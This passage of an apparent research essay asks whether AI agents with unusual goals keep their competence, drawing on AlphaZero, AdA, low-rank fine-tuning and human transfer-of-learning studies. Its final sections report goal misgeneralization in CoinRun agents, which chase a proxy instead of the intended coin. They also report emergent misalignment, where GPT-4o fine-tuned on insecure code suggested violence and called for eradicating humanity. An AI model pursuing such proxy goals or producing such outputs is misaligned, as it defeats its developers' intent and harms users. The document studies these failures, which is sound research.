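A paperclip maximizer is in a much better position. Probably no human has ever wanted paperclips above all else, but people take nearly every step towards making them, for other reasons. They mine iron, draw wire, negotiate contracts and repair machines. How much competence an agent would lack therefore depends less on how strange its final goal sounds than on whether the steps towards that goal resemble things the agent has already learned to do. For paperclips, they would until the agent outgrew human industry and started, say, taking planets apart for iron. An agent that wanted to build hospitals on that scale would run out of familiar methods at about the same point.

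## Can general learning ability make up for missing goal-specific skills?

An agent that runs out of familiar methods can learn new ones. If it learns well, starting without heuristics for its goal may not matter much, because it can acquire them once and use them for as long as it pursues that goal. This is amortization again, since the effort of training is spread over later use, but here the agent does the training itself.

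Suppose each task towards an unusual goal takes an agent 110 units of computation. By spending 1,000,000 units on learning, it could acquire heuristics that cut this to 10. It would then save 100 units per task, so the heuristics repay their cost after

1,000,000 / (110 − 10) = 10,000 tasks

The table compares this agent with one that had the heuristics from the start and pays 10 units for every task.

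| Tasks | Average cost per task, including learning | Multiple of the other agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,010 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 10.01 | 1.001 |

An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a great many tasks, and every copy of it could use what one copy had learned. It would also start to benefit before it had finished learning. If the first 10,000 units of effort spent on learning cut the effort each task took from 110 units to 60, the AI would recover that effort after 200 tasks.

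The agent could also build tools that supply the heuristics it lacks. Xu points out that people routinely build technology to do what they can't do themselves, and he expects general AIs to do the same. An AI that manufactured semiconductors, for example, would build specialized prediction tools instead of just thinking harder. An agent that wanted to hoard pawns could train a network to evaluate positions.

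All this assumes that the agent can find good heuristics for a million units, which it couldn't do for a patternless goal like the scrambled chess score. The agent may also need a new and larger round of learning each time it becomes more capable. The unusual goal would then multiply the resources the agent needs by a constant or growing factor, instead of adding a fixed amount.

### Short lives and single attempts

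An agent that will only do 500 tasks shouldn't use a million units learning to do them faster. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when learning is worthwhile in a very simple case. An agent spends its life choosing between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other's payout varies around an average that is fixed within each life but differs between lives. These averages are centred on −1, so the second machine is usually the worse choice, and an agent can only find out whether it is by playing it, which usually loses money.

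Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the second machine better in about 16% of lives. If a single pull revealed the second machine's average exactly, Lange and Sprekeler's formula implies that trying it is worthwhile only for agents that live at least 14 pulls. If the payouts also vary from pull to pull with a standard deviation of 3, the agent needs about nine pulls to get a useful estimate, and the minimum lifetime rises to nearly 370. Agents with shorter lives do best by always playing the safe machine, even though some would earn more from the other one.

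Lange and Sprekeler also trained neural networks with memory on this problem, and the networks mostly used the strategy that is best according to the formula. But when they trained 1,000 networks close to the threshold, on the side where learning was the better strategy, some explored and others never did. Training can therefore produce an agent that doesn't learn even when it would do better by learning.

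A short-lived agent has to rely on heuristics that something else acquired for it. A mayfly gets them from evolution, and a chatbot, whose conversations may last only minutes, gets them from its developers. The work of training the chatbot is spread over all its conversations, so the length of any single one hardly matters.

Missing skills are harder to make up for by learning when a goal allows only one decisive attempt. An agent that has to deflect a particular asteroid can't spread the effort of learning over several deflections. Learning may still be worthwhile, because an unprepared agent would probably fail rather than succeed with more resources. But the agent can't learn from the result in time, so it has to practise on simulations, harmless asteroids or separate steps of the mission.

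Practising the individual steps of a task may not be enough to learn the whole task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning on the whole task, because they never got it entirely right and so never received a reward. A modest amount of training on how to combine the operations was enough for them to start learning. For a task nobody has done, an agent would need a good simulator to supply examples of how to combine the steps.

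### AlphaZero and AdA

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the classic example of what a general learner can do when practice is easy to get. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of a game and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. They used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network for each game.

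| Game | Program that AlphaZero overtook | Training time | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish (2016 champion) | 4 hours | 300,000 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 |

(The three opponents weren't equally strong, so the times don't show which game was hardest to learn.)

The fully trained AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but what it had learned about which moves were worth examining more than made up for the slower search.

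AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games. In matches, it played on four chips with a minute for each move. Four hours on 5,000 chips is about as much chip time as it would use to play 7,500 games of 40 moves. This leaves out another 64 chips that adjusted the network's weights. For somebody who wanted to play millions of games, learning would take only a small fraction of the total chip time.

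AlphaZero is good evidence that one method can find heuristics for several different goals. It is weaker evidence about unusual goals in the real world, because each game has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. It also didn't make switching between goals easier. Silver and colleagues started every network from random weights, so learning chess didn't reduce the training needed to learn Go.

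In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) did more training in advance so that their agent, AdA, could learn each new task quickly. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with over 10^40 possible tasks. It receives a goal and gets a reward only while the goal is satisfied. The world may also have hidden rules. For instance, when two particular objects come close together, they may vanish and a new one appear. AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights stay fixed, but it remembers its earlier attempts and can use them to work out the rules.

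AdA's performance improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks it had never seen. On one task designed by hand, eight attempts brought its score close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks. Across 30 such tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the humans complained of lag.

Preparing AdA took 100 billion training steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It could then switch to a new task in a few minutes, but its training limited its flexibility. Humans could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, because such situations hardly ever arise in the world it trained in.

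### How little developers need to change

Language models get their general competence from pretraining, in which they learn to predict vast amounts of text. Developers can then give them a new objective by changing very little.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by an AI company, tested low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each matrix of weights W and trains a much smaller correction to it:

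W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single row and B a single column. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then has about 3 million numbers to train, less than 0.04% of the total. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model did as well when only these numbers were trained as when every weight was.

Thinking Machines expected this because ordinary reinforcement learning provides very little information. After each attempt, the model receives about one bit, which indicates roughly whether it succeeded. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which a correction with 3 million parameters can easily hold.

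In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions instead, training 13 parameters raised its score only to 83%. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to the results of full training. The work covers only maths, and the best results came from Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

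Finding a small correction doesn't necessarily take a lot of computation. *Tina* used LoRA to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by over 20%, at a tiny fraction of the usual computing cost.

### Where the competence came from

Twenty-six bytes is only enough to store a short phrase, so nearly all the arithmetic skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers.

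Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found something similar inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on maths mostly strengthened layout features, such as the breaks between steps and the marks around an answer. When the researchers strengthened those features directly in the original model, they recovered about 80% of the improvement. Much of that improvement came from putting answers in the format the strict grader required. But over 2,000 further training steps, the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 41% even when the grader ignored formatting.

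Du and colleagues also picked out 29 problems that a second model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they gave the version from before training 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29. Training had made good answers more likely, but the model could already produce them.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that no amount of later training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. That can't be true of reinforcement learning in general, since AlphaZero had no pretraining and learned everything from the results of its games. The claim looks too strong even for language models. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave tool-using agents 64 attempts at each of 100 problems. The original agent solved 77 at least once, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and an agent trained to imitate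 experts solved only 73.

Still, reinforcement learning has trouble adding skills far beyond a model's current ability because, like Taylor's Minecraft agent, the model has too few successes to learn from. Suppose a model again makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. If it succeeds one time in five, it can learn something from almost every problem, but if it succeeds one time in 100,000, it will have about three successes in the entire run.

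In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on a small number of problems just beyond its ability, so that some attempts succeed and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. With 256 attempts at each test problem, models trained this way improved more consistently than models trained without the guidance. These results fit a consensus described in a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

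So the tiny updates mostly draw out skills the model gained in pretraining. They are good evidence that a model can switch objectives with very little further training when it already has the skills the new objective requires. We can infer much less from them about a goal like making the Earth's mantle flow in a spiral, which may require skills the model lacks.

Models can also learn from material in their prompt, with no change to their weights, but they have been surprisingly bad at it when the material is new to them. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, such as documents, that contain knowledge missing from pretraining. GPT-5.1, the best model it tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though stronger models have come out since. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried twelve ways of helping models find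 and check the relevant material, with limited gains. Often the models were instead missing the local rules, formats and conditions for a complete answer. The user's request left out about 77% of these requirements, although 95.5% of all of them could be traced to the context. Part of the difficulty was therefore working out what would count as success, which AdA never had to do because its environment supplied that information.

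### Why measurement matters more than strangeness

AlphaZero played games with clear results, AdA's world checked its goals automatically, and the language models practised on maths problems with known answers. Each system could make a very large number of attempts and get feedback on them. Heuristics are hard to build for a goal without such feedback, even if the goal is ordinary.

Xu thinks people are much worse at pursuing large iron cubes than at pursuing status. Wanting iron cubes above all else would be very strange, but hardly any goal is easier to practise. The cubes can be checked with a scale and a ruler, and making small ones is decent practice for making large ones. A foundry that made only cubes would soon learn how fast to pour the iron and which moulds crack. If people are bad at it now, that may be mostly because hardly anybody has tried.

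Xu says that it is easy to train powerful systems to optimize a measurable reward, but that an AI that wanted to promote human values would, like people, not know how to train a system for something it can't measure.

Human values are among the most ordinary goals, but some give slow and unclear feedback. Many parents want their children to become contented adults, but the result takes decades, depends on much besides what the parents did, and is hard to measure. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 attempts, one after another, to learn good heuristics. If each result takes a second, the agent needs less than three hours. If each takes a day, it needs about 27 years, and if each takes 20 years, it needs 200,000 years. If it made all the attempts at once, it couldn't use the results of one to improve another.

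An agent can practise on something easier to measure than its goal, such as children's school marks or how satisfied people say they are. It will learn heuristics for getting good marks or satisfied answers, which may or may not help with its goal. A substitute worked well for Sorg and colleagues' bird, which found more worms when rewarded for novelty. But the researchers chose that reward by counting how many worms the bird ate, and without a count they couldn't have told which substitutes were good.

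Even if a goal is measurable, an agent learning to achieve it has to succeed sometimes, or at least be able to tell that it is getting closer. A computer can check a formal proof of a famous conjecture, but an agent that has produced only failed proofs learns little from one more failure. Making cubes is easier to learn in this respect, because a slightly straighter edge gets a slightly better score.

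The strangeness of a goal can also still matter here. A model trained on human writing will probably have its first successes sooner at common goals. For a strange goal, it may need a teacher, easier versions of the task or much more practice. Strangeness is therefore a disadvantage mainly at the start, whereas poor feedback remains a problem for as long as the agent tries to improve.

An agent with a goal it can't measure would keep all its general skills, including doing science, earning money and making plans, but it would have trouble using them to get what it wants. A paperclip maximizer would have much less trouble, because it can count paperclips.

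## What does research on human transfer of learning show?

Psychologists say that learning transfers when practice at one thing changes how well a person does another. This can involve new subject matter, as when a chess player takes up physics, or a new goal in familiar subject matter, as when she tries to hoard pawns. Most research on transfer is about new subject matter rather than new goals, the subject of the orthogonality dispute.

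The research on subject matter is still relevant to the dispute because a new goal usually involves new subject matter. For example, a cancer researcher who switched to making paperclips would have to learn about wire.

### From one subject to another

Teachers once commonly defended Latin by saying that it trained the mind for everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested ideas of this kind by measuring how well people did one task, training them on another, and then retesting them on the first. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably faster. In the tests before and after this training, they marked other words.

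In the first part of their work, Woodworth and Thorndike trained six people and concluded that the benefits of practice carried over to another task only where the two tasks had identical elements. This is now called the common elements theory. Getting better at one task did not necessarily help with a similar one, and could even make a person worse at it. The theory is sensible but hard to refute, because any two tasks have something in common, so a researcher who finds transfer can always name a shared element afterwards.

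In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the same number of pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. He had done better on the real position because he recognized groups of pieces that he had seen many times before, which the random boards didn't contain, and not because he had an unusually good memory for where things are.

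Three players is a tiny sample, but other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Chess memory*, averages 13 versions of it, in which players studied about 25 pieces for ten seconds or less. With more data, a small exception appeared. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards. (A few familiar groups presumably turn up by chance.)

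Skill is uneven even within chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), compared players of similar overall strength who specialized in different openings, the standard ways to begin a game. The players had to recall positions and solve problems from their own opening and from one they didn't play. With positions from their own opening, they did about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. That is roughly 200 rating points, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about 24% of the available points. The players had the same goal in both openings, so the whole difference came from subject matter.

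Familiar patterns can also do harm. In *Inflexibility of experts*, the same researchers set chess problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Stronger players were less affected, which is some evidence that greater competence makes misleading heuristics less damaging. However, the players in this study knew what they were looking for and only had to avoid settling too early.

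People may also fail to think of using relevant knowledge they have. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its way. The doctor can send several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, but only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided. In one experiment, participants first memorised two unrelated stories and one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Without a hint, about a fifth then solved the tumour problem, compared with about nine in ten of those told that one of the stories might help.

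So nearly everybody had the knowledge they needed, and a single sentence was enough to make them use it. When transfer fails, a person's old knowledge may still be useful for the new task, but they may have failed to retrieve it, which is easier to correct than a lack of useful knowledge.

### Training the mind in general

Programs that claim to strengthen memory or attention are the most systematic attempt to produce broad transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, a 2019 study by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined the results of earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. It examined exercises for working memory (what a person can hold in mind while using it), video games, music and chess lessons, and games that involve physical exercise.

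Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the one a person practised, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little or nothing in common with it. Somebody who practises repeating lists of numbers shows near transfer by getting better at other memory tests, and far transfer by getting better at reasoning. Sala and colleagues measured both in the same way, apart from a small correction for sample size:

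g = (average gain of trained group − average gain of comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

| Studies included | Near transfer, from working-memory training | Far transfer, from all programs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only those with an active comparison group | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active comparison group, corrected | 0.19 | 0.00 |

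People in an active comparison group do another demanding activity, so they have similar reasons to the trained group to expect improvement. Publication bias arises because journals are more likely to print positive results. After both corrections, near transfer is about three points on a scale like that of IQ tests, where the standard deviation is 15, and there is no far transfer. Sala and colleagues suspect that even the near transfer comes from better technique at one type of test rather than better memory.

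They call the lack of general benefits "an invariant of human cognition", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The estimate for chess lessons with an active comparison group comes from three studies and is uncertain enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. The typical study had about 20 people per group, while reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 would take about 175 per group, although combining many studies partly makes up for that. Learning to code may do somewhat better than these kinds of training, since studies have found gains in mathematical skill and creative thinking, but the gains are smaller when the comparison group also does an activity. The evidence is strongest against the claim that a few weeks of exercises make people better at thinking in general.

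### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Transfer can be limited even after years of practice at something as general as arithmetic. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) surveyed 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also attend school or have attended it for years.

Researchers posing as customers bought odd amounts of two goods from each child. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees per kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, then pay the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got the amounts right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the same children school exercises. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single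 digit on paper. When the researchers read a similar problem aloud, only 3% could solve it, so the trouble wasn't just with reading or writing.

In Delhi, researchers compared 400 working children with 200 schoolchildren of the same age who had almost no experience selling. The schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to a customer, three sales | 96–99% | 51–69% |
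| Working out imaginary sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The schoolchildren's result on the imaginary sales is less impressive than it looks, because they had unlimited time and most of them used pen and paper. More than a third of the working children solved another market problem, but only 1% of the schoolchildren did. The schoolchildren also calculated too slowly for their answers to be useful at a stall. They were on average a full grade ahead of the working children, and children don't end up working in markets at random. But these differences can't explain why the same working children were excellent in one setting and poor in the other. Banerjee told MIT News that this contrast had always been "the revelation" for him.

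The working children also did worse as problems became less like their usual sales. In the imaginary sales, 96% were right about their own goods at their own price, 88% when the price changed, 69% when there were two goods, and 61% when the two goods came in unfamiliar units, such as a price per piece for something usually sold by weight. Part of that decline comes from having more to remember and calculate. But most of the children could handle sales they had never made, so they hadn't just memorised prices.

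This is a serious problem for the view that agents naturally apply their knowledge wherever it is relevant. Arithmetic is among the most general kinds of knowledge, and these children needed it in both settings.

### General ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test nevertheless tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at completing patterns or recalling numbers, even though these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarize these correlations with a general factor of intelligence, or g (not the g in the formula above). It typically accounts for a little under half of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests.

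A correlation of 0.5 between two tests is substantial but leaves plenty of room for specific abilities. If both tests use the same scale, with an average of 100, someone who scores 115 on the first can expect about 107 or 108 on the second.

These correlations describe differences between people and don't show that practising one skill improves another. Good eyesight would help somebody with both archery and proofreading, but ten years of archery wouldn't make them a better proofreader. Sala and colleagues similarly explain that some people excel in several fields because they learn faster in all of them, so they need little help from what they learned elsewhere. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a century ago that the correlations could instead arise without any single general ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests happen to share some of them.

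The best evidence that experience can raise general ability comes from schooling. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised intelligence test scores by one to five IQ points. Because clever children tend to stay in school longer, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability. The gain per year was about one point in studies that adjusted for earlier test scores, about two in studies of laws that made everyone stay longer, and about five in studies of children born just before or after the cutoff date for starting school.

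A year of school contains perhaps a thousand hours of varied work, so it isn't surprising that schooling has a larger effect than a few weeks of memory games. But it is unclear what these gains consist of, because intelligence tests share some elements with schoolwork, including words, numbers and sitting still to answer written questions. The results of an earlier study by Ritchie and two other colleagues fit better with the idea that schooling improves particular skills than with the idea that it improves g itself. Sala and colleagues seem right to describe the effect of education on general ability as modest but relatively consistent.

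None of this research measures how much of a person's competence is goal-general. The general factor describes differences between people, so abilities that nearly everyone has hardly contribute to it. Almost all adults know that dropped objects fall, that other people have plans, and that it helps to finish one step before starting the next. This knowledge is useful for nearly every goal, and the cancer researcher could use it from her first day of making paperclips. Transfer experiments also leave it out, because both the trained group and the comparison group already have it. They could show very little transfer from practice even if most human competence were general.

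### A new goal in the same subject

The market study contains a small example of a changed goal. The Delhi children had their own money at stake when they sold things to customers, but not when the researchers asked them about an imaginary sale of the same goods at the same price. Even so, 96% got the imaginary sale right. The researchers also paid some children for each correct answer and others a fixed amount, and found no sign that this affected how they did. The children's skill survived these changes of motive, though they did much worse when the problem was presented differently.

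Other experiments have varied the goal. In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) had people learn to control a simulated tank of sea animals. Settings such as salt and temperature affected how many crabs, prawns and other creatures lived in it. Some participants knew from the start how many of each animal they would have to produce. Others had the open goal of exploring how the tank worked. Everyone then had to produce the numbers that the first group had been told about, followed by a new set that nobody had seen.

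Both groups did about equally well on the original target. The explorers did better on the new one and knew more about which settings affected which animals.

To see why this might happen, suppose that the tank follows the rule

extra crabs = 3 × salt − 2 × oxygen

A participant who needs 100 extra crabs might find by trial and error that 40 units of salt and 10 of oxygen work. If she then needs 50 extra crabs with oxygen set at 20, the combination she knows gives the wrong number, and she may have to start again. A participant who has worked out how salt and oxygen affect the number of crabs can calculate that she needs 30 units of salt. The first participant's knowledge is tied to its target, like the ambulance driver's knowledge of how many minutes away the hospital is.

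*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, describes two main explanations. According to cognitive load theory, constantly comparing the present state with the target takes up attention that a person could use to learn. According to the dual-space theory, which Vollmeyer and her colleagues favored, people with a specific target search only for settings that work, while people with an open goal also search for the rule behind them. A machine with a larger working memory might avoid the first problem, but it could still have the second if nothing in its training rewarded it for finding the rule.

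The effect has held up in further experiments. Burns and Vollmeyer (2002), in *Goal specificity effects on hypothesis testing in problem solving*, found it in a simpler system. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) replicated it both with people who operated the system while learning and with people who only watched. This suggests that a goal affects what people notice as well as what they try. Research on category learning is consistent with this: people who practise sorting objects into groups learn different categories from people who practise guessing an object's missing features, even when both see the same examples.

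But an open goal doesn't always help. In *When Do Nonspecific Goals Help Learning?*, 77 psychology students used a simulated lever. Some had the open goal of testing hypotheses about how it worked, while others tried to produce particular values. A lever's behaviour depends on torque, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the pivot. Half the conditions showed this multiplication as the area of a rectangle, and the other half had no such picture. Students with the open goal learned more only if they had the picture. In a further experiment, people controlled a system's outputs by changing its inputs. Exploring helped those with a good model of the system but not those whose model suggested the wrong kind of rule.

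Pretz and Zimmerman, in *When the goal gets in the way*, found that the effect could reverse. Participants predicted how a balance scale would tip with different weights at different distances from the middle. An open goal led some to discover the rule. But among those who never discovered it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems.

Another problem is that many of the experiments compare goals that differ in two ways. "Explore how the tank works" is less specific than "produce 100 crabs", and it is a goal about learning rather than getting a result. *The goal specificity effect on strategy use and instructional efficiency* (2011) points out that earlier research either mixed up these two differences or studied only one type of goal. Some of the explorers' advantage may therefore come from being told to learn. That would make the result less surprising,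 but the people who had learned with only a target in mind would still have been at a disadvantage.

### What the specific target cost

In the tank experiment, people given a specific goal did as well on the original target as the explorers did, and were at a disadvantage only when the goal changed. The explorers had practiced no more than the others, so being ready for either target came with almost no disadvantage.

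The tank experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that people can gain flexibility without a tradeoff, because the tank is a very small world. A handful of numbers describes all of it, and anyone who knows them can reach any reachable target. Wagenmaker and colleagues' guarantee for artificial agents likewise depends on a short list of features that describes the whole environment. On the balance scale, a learner who explores openly but fails to find the rule can end up with neither a general understanding nor much practice at the particular task. If this pattern extends to larger worlds, which these experiments did not test, preparing for many goals would take little effort where an agent can find compact rules and much more where it has to learn cases one by one.

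People who have to keep switching goals rely on both planning and habit. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which people received a new instruction on each trial, either to seek a reward or to avoid a punishment. They partly planned, using what they knew about the environment to pursue the current goal, and partly repeated whatever had worked before. They also sometimes acted on a goal that no longer applied. They did this more with avoiding punishment than with seeking reward, so they steered clear of things that had become harmless. They planned more when seeking rewards.

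A purely factored agent would switch to the new goal at once and show no trace of the old one, while a fully entangled agent couldn't follow the instruction at all without more practice. People fell between the two, and how close they came to either depended on the kind of goal. This supports the suggestion in *Orthogonality is expensive* that human brains belong somewhere in the middle of the curve, although choices in a simple game can't show how the brain stores what it has learned.

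### Why people are a poor guide to AI

The evidence on humans shows fairly clearly that most of what a person gains from practice is narrow, that a modest general ability makes some people better at many things, and that a person's goal while learning affects how useful the results are for other goals. It doesn't establish that an AI with an unusual goal must be at a similar disadvantage, or that it could adapt as easily as the explorers did.

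No participant in any of these experiments acquired a new final goal. The people who controlled the tank didn't care about crabs for their own sake. They wanted course credit or money, were curious, or had agreed to take part and didn't want to be difficult. Like the people Yudkowsky's aliens pay to make paperclips, they pursued the assigned goal as a means to something else, and what they ultimately wanted stayed the same when the experimenter announced a different target. People's willingness to take on arbitrary jobs is limited as evidence for the same reason.

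Heylighen's version of the restriction reading concerns the values an intelligence uses to judge what is relevant, and all the participants kept those values throughout. A quick change from one target to another therefore doesn't refute him, since the same values may have guided attention both times. A slow change wouldn't support him either, because people can find a task hard for many reasons unrelated to their values.

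Humans also share much the same drives, such as hunger, a liking for approval, fear of injury and boredom. Some people want status much more than others do, but researchers can't compare ordinary people with people who are indifferent to food and friendship and care only about iron cubes. If some human skills depend on drives that everyone has, these experiments would never reveal it, because every participant has those drives.

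The amount of training is different too. Participants in a tank experiment practise for a session, cognitive training lasts weeks or months, and the market children had at most a few years of experience. These studies mostly test how practising one narrow task affects performance on another, whereas DeepMind trained AdA on a huge variety of tasks. A lack of far transfer from number games is therefore weak evidence about what such broad training can do.

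The comparison could also mislead in the opposite direction. A person in a laboratory experiment has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and has spent at least two decades learning how the world works. If she masters a new target within minutes, most of the preparation happened before the experiment began. An agent trained from scratch for a single goal might have nothing comparable to draw on.

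Some of the human results may reflect limits that a machine needn't have. The people who failed to connect the general's army with the doctor's rays remembered the story and needed only a reminder to use it. Given enough computing time, a program could check every stored solution against each new problem. Other limits might be worse in a machine. The market children who couldn't do written division could tell that they were stuck and ask a teacher, which a machine might not be able to do.

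A direct test would be to raise two groups of people with different final goals but otherwise the same experience, then compare how well each group learned to pursue the other's goal. No one could do that to children, but a developer can change an artificial system's reward, keep the environment the same, and retrain the system from the beginning.

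## What do trained AI systems show about changing goals while keeping competence?

Researchers have mostly run looser versions of that test. They train an AI system, change something about its training or surroundings, and observe what it does. They may find that goals vary while competence holds, which counts against the idea that the two are closely linked. They may find that competence falls when the goal changes, which is evidence of a penalty for switching. Or they may compare many systems and find that the content of their goals correlates with competence. We would expect such a correlation if the restriction reading were true, but also if any of several more ordinary explanations were.

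### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many varied levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the monsters.

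Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent scores badly in a new environment because it still acts capably but pursues something other than the training reward. If the agent gets stuck or walks into a monster, that is a failure of capability. To tell the two apart, they ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they put the probability of being goal-directed at 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where its target used to be, and at 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost when it started from another square.

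Agents sometimes bump into the coin by accident, so a low score has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin about 59% of the time, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have had this small advantage only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Agents that turned out not to want the coin still played the game well, so their skill did not depend on wanting it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level, but at varying positions there, later found coins anywhere. So a small change in the training levels, with the same game and reward, was enough to produce an agent with a different apparent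 goal. At least for these two goals, neither kind of agent looks much harder to build than the other.

It is much less clear that the skill could be separated from the goal after training. Nobody took an agent that ran to the end and gave it a new goal. The agent learned to jump and dodge while running right, which was how it succeeded in training. "Run right" may therefore be a proxy goal that it learned together with its skill, as a single habit. In that case, its skill and goal are as entangled as the checkmate network's, and the experiment showed only that the agent's goal differed from its designers' goal. A stronger test would be to give the same agent a new goal, such as running left or stopping beside the coin and waiting.

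The agent's inner workings make it less plausible that its goal could simply be replaced. A critic estimated how good each situation was, and an actor chose the moves. The critic gave its highest ratings at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, past the place the critic rated highest. Training had produced two different proxies for the coin, and changing the critic's proxy alone would not have changed where the trained agent went.

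Training also made some goals easier to acquire than others. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the task was nearly all collecting keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, much as Sorg and colleagues' bird did better when rewarded for novelty. This supports a modest restriction on which goals a given kind of training will reach. More varied levels easily weakened this restriction in CoinRun, but less easily in a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese. In the maze, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear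 across quite a large region.

### Narrow training and broad conduct

Language models give a better test in one respect, because they have many skills, not all of which serve the behaviour that researchers change. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

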